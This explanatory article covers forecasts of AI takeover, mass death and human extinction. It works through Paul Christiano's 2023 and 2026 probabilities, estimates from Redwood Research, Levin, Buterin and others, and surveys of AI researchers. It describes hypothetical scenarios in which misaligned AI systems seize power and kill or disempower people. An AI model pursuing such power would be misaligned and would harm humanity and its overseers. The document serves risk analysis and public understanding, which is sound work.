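# AI takeover, mass death and human extinction: why forecasters give them separate probabilities

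## What takeover, mass death and extinction mean, and how their probabilities fit together

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers, heads of AI companies and many amateurs estimate the likelihood of this kind of disaster, usually as p(doom), an informal probability of a very bad outcome from AI. Some forecasters, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2023, prefer to give separate probabilities for different events, such as AI systems taking control and most people dying. These probabilities can differ because either event could happen without the other. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, or a war could kill most of humanity without any AI takeover.

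### The outcomes

"Takeover" refers to AI systems gaining power, regardless of how many people die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases where a group of humans controls the AI systems, such as a coup in which a general conquers the world with obedient AI soldiers. The definition also excludes power that AI systems gain through deals with people, if they largely honour those deals.

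Mass death means that more than half of all living people die, which at today's population is more than four billion. Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in scattered places and different circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. Someone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why no group survives, which is more than a prediction of billions of deaths requires. A population that can no longer have children is not extinct until its last member dies, and Redwood Research counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it and it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

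An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, with or without extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that philosophers wanted a category wider than extinction because some futures with survivors seem about as bad. One of her examples is a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. Another is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves would count such a regime as an existential catastrophe even if it had a 1% chance of falling.

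The table shows how these categories combine. The bloodless takeover and space station scenarios come from *quick polls on agi doom*, a small online poll about what people mean by "doom".

| Outcome | AI takeover | Mass death | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power without bloodshed, bar people from settling space, and let them prosper on Earth | yes | no | no | yes |
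| AI systems seize power, and their industry heats the Earth until nobody survives | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI systems seize power and keep a thousand people alive in a space station forever | yes | yes | no | yes |
| States fight a war with AI-designed weapons; five billion people die and the rest rebuild | no | yes | no | no |
| A human dictatorship rules the world permanently with the help of AI surveillance, and kills nobody | no | no | no | yes |

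Any event that quickly kills everyone also kills more than half of everyone, so a forecaster who gives sudden extinction a higher probability than mass death has made a mistake. An unusual exception would be an AI that caused extinction without killing anyone, by sterilising the whole population and letting people die of old age. Takeover has no fixed place in this ranking. A forecaster can consistently think mass death is more likely than takeover, if wars and engineered plagues seem the bigger danger, or much less likely, if AI rulers would probably let people live.

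### From takeover to extinction

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. For example, rain may fall in a town on 20% of all days but on 80% of days that begin with a black sky, so the probability of rain given a black sky is 80%. Similarly, the probability of extinction given takeover is a judgement about how likely extinction would be if AI systems took over. Someone can put it at 90% and still think extinction unlikely, because they think takeover unlikely.

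Extinction happens either in a future with a takeover or in a future without one, and no future is both. So the two contributions add:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

In an invented example, AI systems take over in 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures, so the probability of takeover is 20%. If the probability of extinction given takeover is 40%, humanity dies out in 80 of those 200. People or their governments stay in charge in the other 800, and if the probability of extinction there is 1%, humanity dies out in 8 of them. Extinction therefore happens in 88 of the 1,000 futures, or 8.8%. Similarly, if the probability of mass death is 60% given takeover and 5% otherwise, it happens in 120 of the takeover futures and 40 of the others, or 16% of the total. One forecaster can therefore consistently give 20% for takeover,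 16% for mass death and 8.8% for extinction.

The probability of extinction given takeover (40%) is easy to confuse with the probability that a takeover was the cause if humanity has died out, which is 80 out of 88, or about 91%. People can also agree about how likely takeover is but disagree about how likely it is to cause extinction. If the 40% becomes 90% and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of extinction rises from 8.8% to 18.8%, although nobody has changed their mind about how hard AI systems are to control.

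### Expected deaths

Forecasters sometimes give an expected share of people killed instead of a probability. This is the average share killed across possible futures, weighted by the probability of each future. The expected share is 50% if an event is certain to kill exactly half of humanity, and also if a coin toss decides whether everyone dies or nobody does. But the chance of extinction is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. The same is true of mass death, since it requires more than half of humanity to die.

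Redwood Research guesses that, if AI takes over, the expected share of living people who die is around 50% and the chance of human extinction is around 25%. The futures with extinction contribute 25 percentage points to the expected share. In the other 75% of futures, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly 26 points.

These figures still do not determine the chance of mass death. If 35% of people died in every future with survivors, none of those futures would pass the 50% threshold for mass death, so the chance of mass death given takeover would be 25%, the same as the chance of extinction. If instead slightly more than half of people died in many of those futures and nobody died in the others, the chance could be as high as about 77%. The expected share of people killed is a fair guide to a randomly chosen person's risk of dying, but a poor guide to whether anyone will survive.

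How much that matters is partly an ethical question. Greaves notes that early extinction looks enormously bad if the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, because it removes all the later people. On "person-affecting" views, which roughly count only what is good or bad for particular people, it is less clear that the absence of those later people makes extinction worse. Someone who holds such a view may reasonably care more about the expected share.

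### What a single p(doom) leaves out

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, which means that people lose control of their future for good, whether or not they survive. Survey questions are often just as broad. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. We can't tell how much of either figure refers to extinction, because the question combined the two outcomes. An answer of 5% could mean a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of survival under AI control, or the reverse.

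Nathan Barnard argues in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can share a p(doom) when one expects AI systems to strip humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. He adds that these outcomes plausibly call for different preventive measures. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all have a p(doom) of 20% and, for simplicity, that none of them worries about extinction without a takeover. Ana thinks takeover is 20% likely and would certainly kill everyone. Ben also thinks it is 20% likely but expects it to kill nobody, and he counts the loss of control itself as doom. Carla counts only extinction as doom, and she thinks takeover is 40% likely, twice Ana's estimate, and would end in extinction half the time.

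There is limited evidence that people use the word "doom" in different ways. *quick polls on agi doom* asked for the mildest scenario that respondents would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 who answered did not include disempowerment. The median respondent gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life, and also a 15% chance of disempowerment without it. The poll's write-up therefore puts the median p(doom) at 15%, but a respondent who held both median views and counted both outcomes would have said 30%. The percentages themselves mean little with so few answers, but they illustrate how a change of definition can double a forecast.

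The gap can be far wider when the comparison is with existential catastrophe. A LessWrong post, *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom*, imagines AI systems that leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies for themselves. Many people would not call that doom, but it is an existential catastrophe by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential. The post concludes that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. One commenter replied that it is absurd to lump the loss of galaxies nobody owns with the violent death of everyone alive. That objection to the category is reasonable, and it is also a reason to check which outcomes a given probability covers.

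Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods or assume different responses to the risk. Isaac King (2024) observes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone, whereas much of the discussion concerns the next ten years or so. A commenter there adds that people usually give p(doom) without saying what they assume will be done about the risk, as if the probability were fixed. Kestin and Soares did state an assumption when they put the 2023 survey question to the audience of a public talk at Harvard. They added the condition that AI companies go largely unimpeded, and the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to come to a talk about AI and extinction, which probably explains much of the difference from 5%, but the added condition also changed the question.

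Splitting p(doom) into steps helps only if the steps include the one in dispute. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to outdo people at every economically valuable task arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at the start later goes wrong and cannot correct itself (p₄). Their formula is

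p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities set to 50%, the tree gives a p(doom) of 19%. With p₁ at 100%, p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%, it gives 20%, even though such AI is then certain to arrive and people most likely stay in charge of it. As Growiec and Prettner say, scenarios with the same p(doom) are not equivalent. Their sense of "takeover" includes rule by a well-meaning AI, which they regard as the best case. The tree has no branch for what happens to people after a misaligned AI takes over. It counts every such future as doom, which they define as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment".

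Forecasters disagree about the missing probability, that of death given takeover, at least as sharply as they do about the probability of takeover. There are two main positions.

One argument is that an AI would spare people even if it cared only slightly about their survival, enough to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on it, because sparing them would take so few resources. Redwood Research holds this view and thinks an AI is more likely than not to care that much.

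The other is that an AI will not give up even a tiny share of its resources for something it does not value, however much it has. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares is president, compares asking an AI for such a share to asking a man with $170 billion for $77.

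## Paul Christiano's 2023 probabilities, worked through

In April 2023 Paul Christiano published a post on the forum LessWrong that gave separate probabilities for AI takeover, the death of most people and an irreversibly damaged future. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. There he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

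### The podcast and the post

Christiano wrote the post because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on the Bankless podcast. The hosts had already interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that possible but not probable. When they asked Christiano about a "Yudkowsky doom scenario", he replied that his own view was a little less extreme, because he expected a more gradual acceleration. Overall, he said, there might be up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. He also gave a 10–20% chance of "AI takeover" with many or most humans dead.

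Both remarks are easy to misread. The hosts had just brought up Yudkowsky, so a listener could reasonably take "doom" to mean extinction. The second remark combines takeover and death, so it is unclear whether 10–20% is the chance of any takeover or only of one that kills most people. The post gives separate probabilities for these, 22% and 11%. Its closest figure to the 50-50 remark is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, and most people stay alive in more than half of those cases.

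Journalists mostly quoted the podcast figures. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave his answer as a 50% chance. Fortune (2023) led with the podcast figures on 3 May, when the post was already public. SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated them a year later, when Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The post gives a 20% probability that most people die, and extinction can't be more likely than that, so anyone who took the 50% as his probability of extinction overstated it by a factor of at least 2.5.

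### The numbers and what follows from them

Christiano counts an outcome as AI takeover if AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. He says this outcome may not be terrible. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that people build take over |
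| | | 7%: those systems do not, but they build smarter AI, and a takeover follows later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover |
| | | 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover |
| | | 9%: most people die for other reasons |
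| | | 15%: other damage, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy |

The two 15% figures are unrelated. The last sum omits the 11% because those deaths happen in futures where AI takes over, which the 22% already covers.

In 1,000 equally likely futures, these numbers mean that AI systems take over in 220, and most people die as a result in 110 of those. In another 90 futures, most people die without a takeover. In 150 more, most people live but humanity ruins its prospects in some other way. None of these outcomes happens in the remaining 540.

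The probability of mass death given takeover is therefore 110 out of 220, or 50%. Without a takeover it is 90 out of 780, or about 12%. Takeover accounts for 110 of the 200 futures with mass death, so close to half of Christiano's risk of mass death comes from something else. He was reluctant to describe those other deaths as "from AI". He was thinking of a world where AI and other technologies speed up change so much that a war or other disaster soon kills people, and he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

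Mass death occurs in 200 of the 460 damaged futures, or 43%. This is an upper limit, reached only if every mass death counts as irreversible damage. If the survivors of a war rebuilt civilisation in 30 of the 90 futures where most people die without a takeover, both counts would fall by 30, and mass death would occur in 170 of 430 damaged futures, or 40%. The chance of extinction given a damaged future is also at most 43%, and probably lower, since some people may survive a mass death. One commenter guessed that fewer than 70% of mass deaths would end in extinction, which would bring the figure below 30%.

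The other 540 futures are not necessarily good. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to a chart of Christiano's numbers that labelled these futures good. The commenter gave the example of a dictator, made immortal by technology, who rules for a thousand years before losing power. That future would be awful for a very long time, but not irreversibly so.

Christiano could thus have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom), depending on which outcome he counted as doom. He said the world seems reasonably robust against extinction but much less so against takeover and other lasting failures, which is why his probability of a damaged future is more than twice his probability of mass death.

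### Loose ends in the 50%

The 50% chance of mass death given takeover is 11% divided by 22%, but those two numbers cover different periods. The 11% is part of the 20%, so it includes only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no time limit. A commenter pointed out that the true ratio could therefore be higher. For example, a further 3% chance that a takeover kills most people after those ten years would raise the ratio to 14/22, or 64%.

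When someone asked about takeovers "further down the line", Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years and that his views were not precise enough to separate the two periods. The 46% relies on the same assumption, because it has a ten-year limit and still includes the whole 22%. But people could die after the ten years even if the takeover happened within them. AI systems could take over in the eighth year and leave people alone until the AI systems' industry made the Earth uninhabitable in the fifteenth. Taken at face value, his numbers therefore imply that the probability of eventual mass death given takeover is at least 50%.

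"Most people" was also vague, and Christiano explained that he meant more than half. He added that his probability of that many people dying was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die. The two numbers are close if most disasters kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. For example, suppose that an average of 85% of people die in the 20% of futures with mass death, and just under 4% die in the rest. The first group adds 17 percentage points to the expected share and the second adds three, for a total of 20%, which equals the probability of mass death.

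The post gives no probability of extinction given takeover. Christiano begins by separating "extinction risk" from the risk of a bad future, but the numbers that follow are for the death of most people. When he adds up the 46%, he relabels the 9% for mass death without a takeover as "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked what "dying" meant, he admitted that he had been imprecise. He had assumed that mass death and extinction were about equally likely without a takeover, and he thought this was "kind of close to true" but was not sure.

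Christiano made no such assumption about takeovers. If nearly every takeover that killed most people also killed the rest, his probability of extinction given takeover would be close to 50%. It would be far lower if AI systems usually kept some people alive. We can't tell from his numbers which he believed. He did say that survival depends mainly on whether AI systems care a small amount about people, and that he had not thought deeply about the question. He cared whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but it made little difference to what he chose to work on, because he thought a world run by AI systems that care little about people would be bad in any case.

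### How firmly he held them

Christiano called the figures best guesses and told readers to treat them as having 0.5 significant figures, a joking way of saying that even the first digit is doubtful. His answers also changed from day to day, often without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his view of mass death given takeover varied as much, the 50% is little more precise than "somewhere between a third and two thirds". The difference between that 50% and the 43% for damaged futures is much too small to be meaningful.

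Only the 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over had any connection with Christiano's day job. He advised readers not to defer to him on that number, and definitely not on the others. The 11% is one of the others, so the best-known estimate of death given takeover derived from the post depends on a number he thought especially weak. The estimate still shows that a prominent researcher who took takeover seriously also considered it quite likely that most people would survive one.

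Christiano's estimates assume that people will try to reduce the risk. In the comments, he put the chance that AI systems built by people take over at 15% with the efforts he expected and 50% with no effort to prevent it. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define. Companies have commercial reasons to fix AI systems that misbehave, and ordinary product work is hard to separate from safety work.

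Christiano was replying to a commenter who put the chance of a very bad outcome above 95% if whatever safeguards people tried turned out to be inadequate. That condition is stricter than Christiano's, since a lack of effort does no harm if the problem turns out to be easy. But he thought they also had a real disagreement. He had little idea how hard it would be to prevent takeover, and he suggested that someone who was sure it would be hard might double his takeover probabilities.

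Doubling the 22% chance of takeover gives 44%. If the chance of mass death given takeover stays at 50%, the chance of mass death through takeover rises from 11% to 22%. But someone who thinks it is very hard to give AI systems the intended aims may also think the systems are unlikely to care about people even slightly, and would then have a reason to raise both the chance of takeover and the chance of mass death given takeover.

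### His figures since 2023

Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. The page for his earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano*, describes his timelines for advanced AI as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In a later interview on the same podcast, also titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

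Christiano also gave new probabilities for the loss of human control, first in a September 2026 footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He gave others in November, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in the interview with Patel. Wells (2026) quotes the lectures at length in *Driverless*.

| Date | Event | Assumption | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | All things considered | One year | 4% |
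| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | All things considered | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026, lectures | AI takeover | Development goes as fast as possible | Three years | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | None stated | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | One year | Significantly more than 10% |

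EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) shows that the rise from 15% to about 50% over three years is partly due to a change of assumption. Christiano hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development.

The one-year figures are harder to compare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presents Christiano's podcast remark as a definite estimate, but Christiano had only said that the risk was nearer 10% than 1%. His 4% from September arguably fits that description, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may still have become more pessimistic between September and the podcast. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

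We can't directly compare the 15% from 2026 with the 22% from 2023, because the 22% covers takeover at any time, while the 15% covers only three years. Someone who gives 15% for the next three years must give at least 15% for all time, but the total could be 22%, 30% or 80%.

All these newer numbers are for takeover or loss of control. Christiano described the risk of deaths only in words. He wrote in September that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence. In Toronto he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. He added that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived. Neither statement about deaths gives a new value for the 50%, and "many people" could be far fewer than half.

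Some headlines overstated his claims. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) grouped his remark that most people could die with warnings of extinction. He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). Wells's subheading turned this into "AI will probably kill most of us", which does not follow, because the most likely of many causes of death can still be improbable. If someone had a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident and no more than a 20% chance of dying from any other single cause, the accident would be their most likely cause of death, but they would still have a 75% chance of not dying that way.

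## Other forecasters and surveys that separate the outcomes

Few forecasters besides Christiano have given numbers that show how likely they think death is if AI takes over. John Clark Levin published estimates on LessWrong in 2026, partly in response to Redwood Research's. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave two numbers on the podcast *Doom Debates*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave his in a forum discussion in 2026, and a commenter on Christiano's 2023 post sketched another set. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

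### Individual forecasts

In the table, "stated" figures are the forecaster's own. "Computed" figures follow from them by arithmetic, sometimes with an extra assumption explained below. A dash means the forecaster gave no usable number.

| Forecaster | Takeover | Mass death | Extinction | Death given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% (stated) | 20%, from any cause (stated) | – | Mass death: 50% (computed) |
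| Commenter under Christiano's post | 30–40% (computed) | – | 15–20% (stated) | Extinction: about 50% (computed) |
| Soares, 2023 | – | – | – | Extinction: perhaps no higher than 90% (stated) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | – | – | Near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence (stated) | Extinction: near-certain (computed) |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | – | – | – | Expected share killed: 50%; extinction: 25% (both stated) |
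| Buterin | – (12% for "doom", stated) | – | At least 9% by 2050 (stated) | Extinction given doom: at least 75% (computed) |
| Levin, 2026 | 37% (computed) | 29–37% (computed) | At most 29% (computed) | Expected share killed: 89% (stated) |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | 35% within ten years (stated) | – | About 9% (computed) | Close to Redwood Research's figures (stated) |

Levin gave a 29% chance of either extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He also estimated that, given takeover, the expected share of people killed is around 89%. He did not show his working, but the number fits if takeover happens in exactly the 37% of futures where at least 1% of people die. If nearly everyone dies in the 29% case and half of humanity dies on average in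 the 8% case, the expected share is (29 + 8 × 0.5)/37, or about 89%.

The calculation assumes an average of 50% in the middle group and no takeovers among the 63%. With an average of 10%, the answer would be 81%, and with 90% it would be 98%. The second assumption matters more. Levin describes the futures with few deaths as ones where the superintelligence is constrained or fairly well aligned, so he probably does not think of them as takeovers. But a bloodless takeover would also belong in that group. If 29 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the chance of takeover would be 66% and the expected share killed would be 33/66, or 50%. This matches Redwood Research's figure, so the apparent disagreement could come partly from what each side counts as a takeover.

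They do seem to disagree about how often a takeover would kill only part of humanity. Redwood Research's figures imply that many takeovers would kill a large part of humanity and spare the rest, but Levin thinks such outcomes are rare. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of those kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that an AI would let billions die as a side effect of its industry and then leave the others alone, because people would fight back once they saw the oceans start to boil. The aircraft comparison is loose, since the death toll in a crash depends on speed and angle, while the toll in a takeover depends largely on the AI's goals. It also gives no reason to think that a takeover is more likely to kill everyone than to kill few people.

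A LessWrong commenter reported Buterin's figures as about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If every such extinction counts as doom, the chance of extinction by 2050 given doom is at least 9/12, or 75%. This differs from the chance of death given takeover, because someone who uses "doom" mainly to mean extinction will get a high ratio whatever they think an AI ruler would do. The commenter considered 75% much too high, partly because powerful AI might not arrive until the 2040s, leaving little time for it to kill everyone by 2050. The commenter's own numbers were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a ratio of 17%. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, although one p(doom) is five times the other.

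The commenter under Christiano's post thought that many people would live "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of takeovers, and so put the probability that everyone dies at 15–20% rather than 30%. The commenter also thought other disasters were unlikely to ruin the future, so nearly all of the 15–20% must come from takeover. If everyone dies in the other half of takeovers, the chance of takeover is 30–40%. But "many" could be a minority of humanity, so the chance of mass death can't be calculated from these figures.

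Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of takeover in the next ten years and said he mostly agreed with Redwood Research's figures for deaths. If AI takes over, those figures put the chance of extinction at 25% and the expected death toll at 50% of humanity. Multiplying each by 35% gives about a 9% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 17.5% of humanity. The ten-year limit applies only to the takeover, and Redwood Research counts extinctions up to 300 years later, so the 9% isn't a forecast of extinction by the mid-2030s.

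Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die is conditional on someone building superintelligence, not on a takeover. To be nearly certain of it, they must also be nearly certain that everyone would die after a takeover, unless people would die in some way that did not involve one. Soares was less definite when he debated the point with Christiano in 2023. He guessed that people would end up dead, apart from possibilities such as distant aliens buying copies of them, but wrote that he was "not sure whether I'd go above 90%" and had not really tried to put a number on it. He also thought most people would regard it as death if industry destroyed their bodies while an AI kept an upload, a digital copy of the brain that it could store or run. Someone who counts uploads as survivors could share his expectations and still give a lower probability of extinction.

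### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and took part in October 2023. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Nearly all of them also answered a general question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

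| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The more specific wording probably brought a vivid story to mind. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the share who gave at least 10% rose only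 from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The 100-year limit left the median at 5% but lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 14.4% as "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment. The general question produced a mean of 9%, even though it assumed advanced AI would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers, and some may have classed disempowerment as merely bad.

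AI Impacts added the first two specific questions in 2022 to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* infers from the similar medians that much of the "extremely bad" probability refers to disasters on the level of extinction. This inference is fair only if permanent disempowerment counts as a disaster on that level, because all the specific questions combine it with extinction.

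The December 2025 forum polls in *quick polls on agi doom* separated the outcomes, assuming that someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people across most tasks). The medians were 15% for mass death and 15% for disempowerment without mass death. If all the mass deaths came with a takeover, these medians would suggest a 30% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of mass death given takeover. The 50% matches Christiano's estimate, but the agreement means little because only 12 people answered the question about deaths and between five and seven answered the one about disempowerment. One respondent put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and said their own probability of catastrophe was much lower.

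Other surveys separate outcomes by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of all living people die within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

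| Catastrophe happens by | Median if AI progress is slow | Median if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Mass death requires at least five times as many deaths as this threshold, so these experts should give it a lower probability, or at most the same one. On another question with a much lower threshold, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Neither question is about who holds power afterwards. A plague that terrorists engineered with an AI's help could count in both, without any takeover.

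The institute also used the 10% threshold in its 2022 forecasting tournament. Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked about extinction separately from the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually accurate records. These are among the few survey medians that cover extinction alone.

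The format of the answer can affect estimates far more than the wording of the event. In research the institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, while people who gave odds as one in some number gave a median 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. The number 5 may look small on a scale from 0 to 100. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that researchers who are not used to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something much smaller. If that is common, a median of 5% shows that people took the possibility seriously enough not to write zero, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

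### How far the numbers can be compared

The gap between the AI researchers and the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed suggests that results depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a similar question with a deadline of 2100. Their median was 25%, between the figures for the other two groups. Like the Harvard audience, most of them had probably already decided that the risk deserves attention.

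Self-selection is a smaller problem in the survey of researchers. Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, which leaves room for bias, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5%, the same as the overall median. The overall figure therefore did not result from concerned researchers volunteering in large numbers. Grace and colleagues caution, however, that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting.

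Even within one group, people can give the same answer while interpreting the question differently. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought extinction quite likely if people lost power. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The median of 25% combines these views.

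A precise definition prevents that confusion but can leave out the outcome a forecaster considers most likely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

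If AI systems seized power, built a vast economy and kept two million people alive, the outcome would meet neither condition in the institute's definition of existential catastrophe. A commenter on the project objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe the commenter expected from AI takeover. Someone who shared that view and gave 20% under the institute's definition would give about 80% under a broader one. The gap between the two groups is too wide for definitions to explain, but neither group's estimate can be used as a probability of takeover.

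Writers also sometimes relabel forecasts when they cite them. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. They compare this with Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of one in six overall and about one in ten from AI, which they also describe as probabilities of extinction. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive, so those futures may account for part of the difference.

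Dividing a group's median for one outcome by its median for another is also unreliable. Suppose that three people give 10%, 20% and 90% for takeover and, in the same order, 9%, 1% and 10% for extinction through takeover. The medians are 20% and 9%, so dividing them gives a 45% chance of extinction given takeover. But the individual ratios are 90%, 5% and 11%, and their median is 11%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it measured how much of all catastrophic risk its experts attribute to AI. It calculated each person's ratio and then took the median, which was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. A survey could measure the probability of death given takeover in the same way, by asking each person for both probabilities, but none of the surveys above reports such a figure.

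## Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone, and what sparing people would cost it

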